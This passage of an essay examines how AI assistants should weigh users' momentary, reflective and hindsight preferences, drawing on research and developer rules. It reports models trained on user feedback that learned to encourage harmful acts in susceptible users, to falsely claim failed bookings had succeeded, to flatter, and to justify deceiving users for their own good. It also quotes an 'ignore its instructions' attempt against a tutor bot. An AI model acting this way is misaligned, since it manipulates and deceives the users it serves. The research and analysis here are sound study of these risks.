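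A user who plans less far ahead does best, by their own impatient standards, by accepting the tempting item every time. The algorithm then keeps offering it, and this user's record looks like that of someone who prefers it. So the users whose behaviour most needs correcting are the least likely to correct it.

Shirali finds that a signal requiring a little effort can help, such as an extra click to show disinterest. Suppose the click reduces the user's payoff by 0.5 and the tempting item holds the user twice as long as the better one. The user can click and still accept the tempting item about half the time, so the first step is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 instead of 0. The required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

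This is a mathematical result that Shirali doesn't test on users. It assumes that users know how much each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how each kind of user behaves. Real users often don't know what a system will infer from a refusal, so many would probably need a longer horizon than the formula gives, or would never try. The extra click does at least let users signal something about an item without giving it up.

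### Asking people directly

A developer could also have the assistant ask the user the next afternoon whether they were glad they had stayed up to watch, which logs don't record. Asking about randomly chosen nights, including those when the user went to bed, would avoid relying on people who complain. The assistant could also ask beforehand how tired the user expects to be and compare the answer with how tired they turn out to be, which would help detect misjudgement.

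The answers depend on the question, though. People asked "Was it a good evening?" may judge the outcome, while people asked "Was it a sensible choice?" may judge the decision. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised April 2026) illustrates the difference with a driving game. A vehicle loses a point for each move and gains 50 for reaching its goal. It can enter a tunnel that lets it out at a random place, and at one exit it hits a sheep and loses 50. A person could reasonably prefer a stretch of play that ends better because of a lucky exit, or one that shows better decisions, but training has to rely on the assumption that everyone compares them by one particular rule.

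Developers usually try to find the rule that best describes how people answer. *Influencing Humans* instead tries to make people's answers fit the rule. Participants in one experiment saw the score the rule gave each stretch of behaviour, and those in another were trained to apply the rule. Both methods made the answers follow it closely. In a follow-up, people trained on one game had to use their rule in a new one, and the training no longer worked for one of the rules, perhaps because the task was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some rules in some settings.

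The researchers say they don't want to change what people value, only how people use those values when they answer. They could separate the two in the game because points fixed the value of everything, but the bedtime user has no such points. If a developer trained this user to judge only the decision, the user would stop reporting regret on nights when they were merely unlucky. The developer may want this, but the developer, not the user, would have decided that luck doesn't count. If the user's answers then fit the model better, that isn't evidence that the model has captured what the user would regret. The problem is smaller in most current chatbot training, where people compare single replies and the rules largely coincide, but it will matter more if people start to judge long series of actions.

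People may also answer in ways meant to influence the assistant's future behaviour. *Influencing Humans* cites research in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted. The bedtime user might say they regret every late night, including some they enjoyed, because they want a stricter assistant. That answer tells the developer something useful about the user's reflective preferences, but it overstates how often the user regrets staying up.

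Some questions may have no answer yet. Suppose the user can't say whether seeing their sister's episode was worth a ruined day at work, because they can't weigh one against the other. If the assistant insists on a yes or no, they may say yes this week and no the next. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that people forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to a system that learns from their choices. In the kind of model the paper uses, a system that is certain what someone wants but models them as irrational has less reason to leave decisions to them. A developer can avoid this mistake by letting people answer that they can't compare the options, and by building the system to treat that as a real answer rather than noise.

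## When the assistant changes the person who will judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, studies AI assistants that can alter the preferences they are meant to satisfy. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better. Its developer has trained it to maximize her future satisfaction. The assistant could keep encouraging her to eat well, and she might be glad of it in a year. It could also soothe her worries about her health and order burgers, and a year later she would be eating badly but would no longer mind or regret it.

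An assistant can lower regret by choosing better or by turning the user into someone who regrets less, and a low regret score doesn't show which it did. Simulated hindsight, as in RLHS, keeps the assistant's claims out of the forecast of outcomes, but it assumes that the user's values stay the same.

The other two targets have the same weakness. An assistant that serves momentary preferences can play a trailer at 23:38 and then satisfy the craving the trailer triggered. One that serves reflective preferences can choose which facts the user considers, and in what order. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for gradually steering users towards wants that are commercially or politically valuable to someone else.

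### A model in which preferences can change

Developers usually describe a training problem with states of the world, actions, and one fixed reward function that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes anything in their head that affects how they would score an event, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and the person:

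T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability that the world moves from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁ and the person from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ when the assistant takes action aₜ. Every θ has its own reward function, so one person can score the same event differently before and after a change. A developer who wants to add up the scores over H steps has to decide whose scores to use:

- initial self: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)
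- current self at each step: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)
- final self: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H)

The first resembles an assistant that records someone's reflective preferences once and never updates them. The second is close to serving momentary preferences, and the third is close to serving least-regret preferences.

In the paper's first toy example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now scores each step without them at 10 and each step with them at −100. As a believer, he would score a step without them at −100 and a step with them at 100. Over three steps, the totals are:

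| Who judges | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Initial self | 30 | −300 |
| Current self at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final self | 30 | 300 |

The last two rows reward the system for converting Bob. If the final self judges, a single step is enough, because the converted Bob scores his own conversion at 100. If the current self judges, conversion scores higher than leaving him alone only from the third step. Over two steps, conversion scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20.

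Having the system plan only a step or two ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a good reaction now but makes people distrust the service later, so a system has to look further ahead to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

Judging by the initial self protects Bob here only because he starts out as a sceptic. If he is already a believer when the developer records his preferences, an assistant following the same rule keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it pushes him back towards them. The paper calls this "reward lock-in".

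### The same numbers with a different story

In a second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to work out. Once she is energized, she wants it to nudge her, even on days when she is tired and would object. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob, so the rules that convert Bob also get Diana to exercise, while the rule that protects Bob leaves her on the couch.

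Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no rule that uses only these scores can do both. A developer could add the information that Bob's new scores depend on false beliefs, and judge every outcome as he would if his beliefs were true. This would probably separate the two cases, but it wouldn't help when an assistant changes someone's tastes, for example by getting them interested in golf, because there may be no false belief to correct.

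Judging by the initial self doesn't always prevent influence, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. The assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will hate being one. His initial self rates a life of poetry highly, so an assistant that serves that self encourages him and keeps him writing long after he wants to stop.

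An assistant that scores each step by the person's preferences at that step can favor a change that neither version of the person wants. Suppose someone scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while their influenced self would score these at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer to be left alone. Yet over three steps, leaving them alone totals 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

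Defending the influence on the grounds that it makes the person happier assumes that the two versions of the person use the same scale. They may not, and Carroll and colleagues point out that both versions could also exaggerate. Bob could score conversion at −10,000 to prevent it, and the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response.

### Training on users who can be won over

The toy examples show what a perfect optimizer would do. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ordinary training leads language models to similar strategies. The researchers mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied their feedback. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or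 bad feedback, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
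| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | The good experience they had if they tried it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more of them tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The third setting is closest to Alice's case. The simulated users were undecided about a harmful choice, and those who made it enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model could therefore improve its ratings by changing what users did before they judged it. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, because every user who makes the harmful choice has a good experience.

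In these runs, all users rewarded harmful behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy setting with a mix of users. The background information described some as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they still rewarded encouragement. It described the rest as independent, and they gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising the others appropriately. After training, it scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

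The remedies worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped more. In the booking setting, though, the model trained on the filtered conversations stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

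These results show that an assistant can learn through training to find users who will approve of harmful behaviour. They are weaker evidence that it can learn to lastingly change what people want, because no real users took part and the conversations had only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce much more harm than the short conversations did. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that manipulative replies still affected behaviour a week later, but someone can keep following a chatbot's suggestions for a week without any change in their values.

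### What later experiments add

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with a different algorithm. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and the study measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the other users. This gap tended to shrink with model size in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84) but grow with model size in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72, respectively).

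The researchers attribute the reversal to features of the settings, such as the role the model plays and how it can recognize a susceptible user. The therapy prompts state the user's traits. In the other two settings, the model has to infer them from how the user writes, and larger models may be better at this. All 11 models are fairly old and small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in current systems.

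In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model can't distinguish users who want validation from those who don't. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in conversations with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes, half by people the forum had judged at fault.

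Before training, the model endorsed about 34 per cent of the people at fault. For every 10 percentage points that the researchers added to the share of validation-seekers, this figure rose by 3 to 4 points. Without any validation-seekers, it stayed about the same. The model also became readier to endorse people who weren't at fault, and it distinguished the two groups about as well as before.

Asking for honesty gave users no measurable protection from flattery. Endorsement of people at fault rose by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't. Users who want candour can get flattery because other users rewarded it.

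When the researchers stated the users' goals during training, the model mostly targeted users seeking validation, much as in the 2024 experiments. It endorsed at least 96 per cent of them whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other users who were at fault less often than before training. The two studies are therefore consistent, since a model learns to treat susceptible users differently if it can recognize them, and otherwise extends some of that treatment to everyone.

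Developers could check who supplies the feedback and test separately how the model treats people who are at fault and people who ask for honesty, since Zhang and colleagues found that standard benchmarks missed the change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a more direct remedy: constrain training so that the model agrees with users' stated views no more often than it did before, but otherwise stays as close as possible to the model that unconstrained training would have produced. This constraint targets agreement, so it might not stop a model from talking someone out of a booking.

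### "They will thank me"

Williams and colleagues also had a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and often endorsed deceiving users for their own good. This text may not reflect how the model produces its replies. But the justification resembles a familiar defence of paternalism, on which overriding someone's wishes for their own good is acceptable if they will later approve of it.

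The idea is most plausible for children. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will come to see the sense in them. In 2019, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. As Carroll and colleagues summarize it, a nudge is legitimate if the person later judges that it made them better off.

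Diana's nudge passes this test, but so does Bob's conversion. The test works for a child partly because parents expect the child's judgement to mature for reasons that have little to do with any one restriction. It fails when the interference itself produces the approval. (Someone can also be sincerely glad of a bad choice, as with the young mother who loves her child, even if nobody manipulated them.)

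Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) raised the related problem of adaptive preferences, which change without the person intending it, as when people stop wanting what they can't have. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Martha Nussbaum developed the point in *Women and Human Development* (2000), which describes malnourished women in rural India who had not regarded themselves as malnourished, so their lack of complaint was poor evidence that they had enough to eat.

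An assistant can create preferences like these by controlling what a person encounters. Suppose it keeps declining a user's party invitations because parties tire the user. After a year, friends stop inviting the user, who now claims to have always preferred quiet evenings. The user is content and wouldn't change anything, so what the assistant did passes a test of later consent.

But people also adapt in ways nobody should want to undo. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to what she can still do. If an assistant discounted her love of swimming because of its origin, it would keep serving a wish she can no longer fulfil. The objection shows that later approval isn't enough, but not which later preferences to ignore. It would help to know whether she could have returned to running and whether she had seen her other options. If the assistant never mentioned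 the parties to the user with no invitations, both considerations are reasons to discount that user's later preference.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

In 2019 the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that people whose values change should decide by a weighted average of what their different selves value. The average can include past selves as well as present and future ones, so an ambition someone had at 20 may still have some weight at 50. His theory concerns people making their own decisions, but a developer could try to build it into an assistant.

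With only two selves and one step, Bob's case is easy to calculate. If the converted self gets weight w and the present self gets the rest, then

value of not showing the theories = 10(1 − w) − 100w = 10 − 110w

value of showing them = −100(1 − w) + 100w = −100 + 200w

The second is greater when w is above about 0.35. At a weight of 0.3 the system leaves Bob alone, and at 0.5 it converts him. Diana has the same scores, so the same threshold applies to her. To protect Bob and nudge Diana, a developer has to choose a weight below the threshold for the converted Bob and one above it for the energized Diana, because the formula doesn't set the weights itself.

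This still improves on letting one self decide everything, because it makes the trade-off explicit. It also allows for compromise when a change would help a later self a lot and bother the present one only slightly. But it requires measuring the benefits and harms to all the selves on a common scale.

Carroll and colleagues raise two further difficulties. First, if the person sets new weights at each decision, their plans may be inconsistent. Bob might give his converted self a weight of 0.1 today, then raise it to 0.9 once converted and abandon the plan. Second, it is unclear how to separate the weights from the scores. Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he cares about becoming a contented believer, in which case a low weight would count the same attitude twice. An assistant that can change Bob's values can presumably change his weights too.

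### Requiring every self to agree

Pettigrew later proposed a stricter test for nudges, that the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues generalize this to assistants that take many actions. Their rule allows a course of action only if every version of the person that the assistant could bring about considers it at least as good as the assistant doing nothing. The assistant then chooses a permitted option that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another.

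This rule does allow some change. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves think staying stuck is the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. But the rule gives no basis for choosing between them, so the assistant could determine Taylor's career arbitrarily.

The rule also bars the assistant from changing Bob or Diana, because each objects beforehand. Since it requires approval from every self the assistant could produce, one unreasonable possible self can veto a change that all the others welcome. A language tutor that could conceivably turn a student against foreign languages would need that version of the student to approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings the rule would require the assistant to do nothing.

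### Comparing with life without the assistant

People change anyway, so an alternative is to compare the user with the person they would have become without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues consider one version in which the assistant serves the preferences the user would have had without it, and another in which it serves the user's current preferences but must not change how they develop. The results of the toy examples for these two versions and their original rule are below.

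| Rule | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the preferences they would have had without the assistant | Leaves him alone | Leaves her on the couch | Encourages him to become a poet |
| Serve current preferences without changing how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves her on the couch | Leaves him alone |
| Act only if every self agrees | Leaves him alone | Leaves her on the couch | Leaves him alone |

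The first version still makes Derek miserable, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition. The second avoids this but rules out much of what people want from a tutor or therapist, whose purpose is partly to change them. Neither version works well if the person would have changed for the worse anyway. If Bob's friends were about to convert him to conspiracy theories, an assistant that served the preferences he would have developed without its influence would start showing him those theories.

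The comparison is also hard in practice, because nobody can observe how a user would have developed without the assistant. A developer can withhold the assistant from a random group, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT, but this measures average effects rather than what would have happened to Bob. For some services, it isn't clear what doing nothing means. A news feed has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of ordinary news as the baseline in the clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary.

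*Constructive Alignment* relaxes the comparison by allowing some influence. It measures how far a person's expected preferences under the assistant differ from those under a baseline, then limits both the shift in any one step and the total over time. This could prevent sudden conversions and leave time to notice slow ones. But a limit on distance treats a change for the better like a change for the worse. If Bob and Diana would change by the same amount, a limit tight enough to protect Bob would also stop Diana's trainer. Many small shifts within the limit can still add up to a large change in a direction the person would have rejected.

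### Asking before the change

A developer could also require the user's consent before the assistant tries to change them. This would protect Bob and, if the assistant had to describe the change honestly, Alice too. She asked for help with eating better, and would be unlikely to agree to an assistant making her stop caring about it. A consent rule would let people request changes that other rules would forbid, such as learning to enjoy exercise or becoming less anxious.

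Asking works best when the person can understand the change in advance. Someone deciding whether to become a parent can't fully understand how it will change them, and many smaller changes develop over months without anyone planning them. If an assistant asked permission for every possible side effect, most users would accept the long list without reading it. The assistant's wording could also influence the answer. Alice may say yes to "Would you like me to help you relax about food?" but no to "Would you like me to make you care less about your health?"

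The answer can also depend on when the assistant asks. Diana welcomes nudges when she is energized and refuses them when she is tired, so if the trainer asks on Sunday after a run, she agrees to be nudged on Tuesday, then objects when Tuesday comes. Her Sunday consent seems a reasonable basis for a nudge because she knows both states well and will be in both again. Bob would also consent to more conspiracy theories once converted, but by then the system would already have changed him.

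## What an assistant should do when the three conflict

An assistant that knew a user's momentary, reflective and least-regret preferences would still have to decide what to do when they conflicted. A real assistant has to guess at the last two, so it also has to consider what happens if it guesses wrong.

### Four requests

A user who has just read a colleague's criticism dictates a furious reply and tells the assistant to send it now. A second user wants the assistant to buy a $2,000 bicycle they first saw ten minutes ago. A third asks it to submit their resignation tonight so that they can open a bakery. A fourth told it last week to block a video app after 11 p.m., and at 11:40 p.m. asks it to lift the block.

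| Request | Serving momentary preferences | Serving reflective preferences | Serving least-regret preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry message | Sends it | Saves a draft, unless the user would stand by it when calm | Predicts the colleague's reaction and probably saves a draft |
| Bicycle | Buys it | Buys it if it fits the user's budget and plans | Buys it if the shop takes returns, and otherwise checks whether similar buyers still ride theirs |
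| Resignation | Submits it | Submits it if the user has thought the plan through | May submit it even without much of a plan, if the user would always wonder about the bakery |
| Limit | Lifts it | Keeps it, because the user foresaw this request | Lifts it for an evening the user will be glad of, and otherwise keeps it |

The last two columns differ most over the resignation. An assistant that serves reflective preferences looks for signs that the user has thought it through, such as savings or a costed plan. One that minimizes regret has to choose the date at which regret is judged, and if it looks decades ahead, Gilovich and Medvec's findings support trying the bakery.

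Each assistant can misread the user by carrying out a lapse or by obstructing a settled wish. An angry message may end a working relationship, while holding back a considered complaint usually delays it by a few minutes. If buying the bicycle was a mistake, the user has to take it back to the shop, or loses $2,000 if it can't be returned. The employer may refuse to take back someone who resigned on impulse, but a would-be baker whom the assistant talks out of leaving may lose the career they wanted and never find out. If the assistant wrongly lifts the limit, the user loses some sleep and the next limit becomes less credible, whereas wrongly keeping it usually means the user misses an evening's entertainment.

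These costs determine how sure the assistant needs to be. Let L be the cost of carrying out a request that was a lapse, C the cost of holding back when the user meant it, and p the chance of a lapse. Carrying out the request has an expected cost of pL, and holding back has one of (1 − p)C. Holding back is therefore better when

p > C/(L + C)

This assumes that holding back prevents all the harm of a lapse and costs nothing if the request was one. With some illustrative figures:

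| Request | L | What the assistant does instead | C | Better if the chance of a lapse exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry message | 40 | Waits ten minutes | 1 | 2% |
| Bicycle, returnable | 3 | Waits overnight | 1 | 25% |
| Bicycle, final sale | 30 | Waits overnight | 1 | 3% |
| Resignation | 60 | Waits overnight | 1 | 2% |
| Resignation | 60 | Refuses to submit it | 60 | 50% |
| Limit | 4 | Keeps it until morning | 4 | 50% |

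The two rows for the resignation differ only in the assistant's response. A slight suspicion of a lapse is enough to justify waiting overnight, but refusing is justified only if the assistant thinks a lapse is more likely than not. High stakes therefore justify a short delay much more easily than a veto, because a user who meant to resign could also lose a lot from a veto. A deadline can reverse the advice to wait. If the bakery's lease is on offer only until midnight, waiting overnight may harm the user as much as refusing would.

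### From complying to declining

The assistant has several options between obeying and refusing. The table orders them by how much they constrain the user, using the angry message as an example.

| Response | What the assistant does | Conditions that justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Sends the message | The stakes are low, the user can undo the action, or the wish is clearly settled |
| Inform | First mentions that the whole team will receive it | The user may lack a fact that would change the decision |
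| Ask | Asks whether to send it as it stands | The request is ambiguous or out of character, and answering takes little effort |
| Remind | Mentions that the user wanted to repair things with this colleague | The user calmly expressed a conflicting wish and hasn't withdrawn it |
| Delay | Schedules it for ten minutes' time | The action is hard to undo, waiting costs little, and the mood will probably pass |
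| Hold to an earlier instruction | Keeps it until morning under a rule the user made | The user made the rule for this situation, and nothing important has changed |
| Decline | Refuses to send it | The message would seriously harm someone else, for example by threatening them |

Informing the user is enough for the one whose exam has moved, but not for one who is merely tempted. Asking takes up the user's attention, and if the assistant asks about everything, the user soon says yes to everything. Reminding users of their own words puts more pressure on them than asking does, and doing it five times in one evening is nagging.

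Delaying an action is the first response that departs from the user's instruction. A delay constrains the user much less if they can override it, for example by pressing "send now". Holding the user to an earlier instruction constrains them more, but they gave the assistant the authority to do so. An assistant that declines relies on its own judgement or its developer's, which is hard to justify when the choice mainly affects the user.

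An assistant can often make the action easier to undo and then comply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who wants old promotional emails deleted. It recommends that the assistant offer to archive them, so that the user can recover any they later want. The assistant could also buy the bicycle from a shop that accepts returns, or lift the limit for one episode. It could draft the resignation letter and also find out whether the employer offers unpaid leave.

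Whether a wish is settled depends less on how strongly the user expresses it than on its history. Suppose a user asks for help with a resignation letter after a bad meeting, but has talked about becoming a baker in different moods over two years, saved nine months' rent and discussed the plan at home. That wish is settled, and an assistant shouldn't treat it as an impulse just because the decision is large. Repetition alone doesn't prove that a wish is settled, however, because present bias can also lead someone to keep sending rude messages they don't mean.

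### Paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good, without their consent. John Stuart Mill argued against it in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to force them. Mill would therefore allow the assistant to inform, ask and remind, but would be much more suspicious of the later steps.

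Mill made an exception that bears on the angry message. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the bystander should only warn them, unless the person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. A furious user might be too excited to reflect, though someone who disliked the message could easily say that about its author.

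Mill argued that people know their own circumstances and feelings better than outsiders do. This argument is weaker against an assistant with access to years of someone's messages, which may record their past regrets better than they remember them. He also argued that people develop judgement by making choices, and this applies just as strongly to an assistant. A user whose assistant intercepts every rash message may never learn to hold back without it.

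In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended nudges as a mild form of paternalism, because they forbid nothing and leave financial incentives largely unchanged. Their best-known example is a cafeteria, where some food has to come first in the line and people tend to take what comes first. Since the manager can't avoid influencing customers, they suggest arranging the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". An assistant that drafts a reply has the same problem, because it has to highlight either "send" or "save". A ten-minute delay before sending would be a nudge as long as the user had a visible way to skip it.

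But "as judged by themselves" doesn't specify when people make the judgement. The furious user wants to send the message now, but by tomorrow may wish they had saved it instead. Thaler and Sunstein generally give more weight to what people would choose with full attention, complete information and self-control, which is close to a reflective preference.

Robert Sugden replied that nudgers are too quick to assume that people see their unhealthy habits as failures of self-control. Someone can agree that they ought to eat better without wanting help to do it. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people have an interest in being able to get what they want when they want it, even if their wants are inconsistent, provided they accept their choices as their own. On this view, someone who praises saving in January and buys a bicycle in April wanted different things in different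 months. Neither want is truer than the other, and the assistant should let them act on both.

This is a strong objection to an assistant that uses statistics about other people to infer that a user's choice is a lapse. It is weaker when the user disowns the impulse and asks for help, as many people do when they set limits on their own phone use. It also doesn't help a designer decide which button to highlight. The designer could ask users which default they want, but then the assistant would be following the user's instruction instead of nudging.

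### Authority the user grants

In the 1980s, the economist Thomas Schelling discussed the case of a pregnant woman who tells her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during labour, even if she asks for it. When she does ask, the doctor has two conflicting requests from the same person. An assistant is in a similar position, with far less at stake, when a user tells it to ignore their 23:40 requests and then makes one.

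Schelling did not think the earlier self was always right. As a boy, inspired by a film about an Antarctic expedition, he decided to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. He woke up too cold to fetch the blanket and resolved to put it back the next day. But the earlier self got its way every night, only because he was always warm again at bedtime, when he chose his blankets.

An instruction doesn't gain special authority by coming first. The user's limit on the video app has better support because the user set it for the conflict that has now arisen. They expected to want the app at 23:40 and decided that this wish shouldn't count, and the late request to lift the limit usually involves nothing they had overlooked. Also, if users can cancel every limit as soon as it becomes inconvenient, none of them can make an effective commitment, including those who would pay for one.

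The assistant can test the limit by asking about it when the user is neither making resolutions nor tempted to break them, such as after breakfast. The young Schelling, for example, might have put the blanket back if someone had asked him at noon. A user who keeps the limit after being asked on several mornings has confirmed it with some experience of its drawbacks.

A good commitment also specifies who can cancel it. A user might be able to cancel a television limit themselves after a 20-minute wait, which would allow real changes of plan without requiring the assistant to judge their reasons. For a gambling limit, they might prefer to require a named friend's agreement. Gwern's *Guardian Angels* (2026) describes a similar arrangement between people. The writer's great-aunt no longer trusted herself to recognize phone scams, so she let her voicemail fill up and had her daughter screen everyone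 who wanted to reach her.

Permanent commitments are harder to defend. Mill thought that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because freedom doesn't include the freedom to give it up. Even smaller limits should expire, since the user's circumstances and values may change. An instruction given calmly can also be harmful from the start. Someone with an eating disorder might think carefully and then tell the assistant never to help them order dinner. The assistant shouldn't enforce that just because the instruction came before the hunger.

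A clinical example suggests how users could write such rules themselves. In The Straits Times' *Your chatbot isn't a therapist*, the psychiatrist Divya Saini and the psychologist Natasha Bailen describe people who repeatedly ask a chatbot about the same health worry. Each calm answer brings brief relief and strengthens the urge to ask again. A relative would eventually lose patience, which sometimes pushes the person to seek professional help, but the chatbot keeps answering.

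For patients who can't give up the habit, Saini and Bailen suggest pasting instructions into the chatbot in advance, telling it to withhold reassurance about particular worries and encourage the patient to sit with the distress until it passes. Some patients have reported asking less often because they knew they wouldn't get the relief. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is plausible that instructions added before the urge arrives make asking less rewarding, so the patient doesn't have to resist by willpower each time.

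The instruction is narrow, and it gives the chatbot something to do besides refuse. It still needs an exception for new facts. If a patient who has asked about the same harmless headache forty times reports sudden weakness in one arm, the chatbot should tell them to get urgent medical help. The patient can also delete the instruction or open another chatbot, so it works as what Saini and Bailen call a speed bump.

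### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The developer's rules partly determine whether such an instruction still applies after a later, conflicting request. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a later message overrides an earlier one from a source with the same authority. Read literally, this rule means that "Just tell me I'm fine" cancels the instruction to withhold reassurance, and the 23:40 request cancels the noon message. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but their summaries mention no change to this rule.

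A developer's instruction has more authority than a user's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives hints but no solutions. When a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, it keeps giving hints. A company could use this ranking to build an app in which users set binding limits for themselves. If a ChatGPT user only types a limit into a conversation, they can override it much more easily in their next message.

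The rest of the document softens the rule about later messages. OpenAI wants its models to consider the user's intent, history and long-term goals, and to push back politely when a request seems contrary to the user's best interests. The models must still respect the user's final decision, and they mustn't act unasked. A model may advise a user about a quarrel with a colleague, for example, but may not message the colleague on its own initiative. For the angry message, these rules permit most of the milder responses and discourage a veto.

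OpenAI is stricter about reliance. In October 2025 it added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. According to OpenAI, the section has the highest level of authority, so users can't switch it off. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. If someone calmly decides that they prefer a chatbot to friends, OpenAI appears to put their wellbeing ahead of that preference.

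Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to targeting reflective preferences. It asks Claude to consider what a user wants now, the goal behind the request and the user's long-term flourishing, while respecting their right to make decisions about their own life. Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if they have said they want to improve, they may not endorse relying on Claude. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Anthropic says Claude should generally favour autonomy over welfare. On that basis, Claude could express doubts about the bakery but should then help with the resignation.

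In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, it was trying to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether users liked an answer in the moment. It introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It also said that ChatGPT should help the user think through a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it.

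In the same statement, OpenAI says it monitors whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits are a better sign of usefulness than long sessions, but a rising return rate could reflect usefulness, dependence or both.

Company revenue creates a similar problem. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and it earns more from subscriptions when users stay and from advertising when it holds more of their attention. It announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. An assistant that told a lonely user to phone a friend could help that user but reduce its developer's revenue.

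None of this proves that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to waste people's time, and the rules forbid some obvious abuses. For example, when a user with little money asks about upgrading, OpenAI wants the model to say that the free plan may be enough. But training can produce behaviour that nobody intended. In March 2026 OpenAI updated a model to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of replies, which training on immediate reactions could have favoured. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Outsiders could judge the company's priorities better if it published cases where it kept a change that users valued weeks later, even though they used ChatGPT less.

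### Assistants that warn of regret

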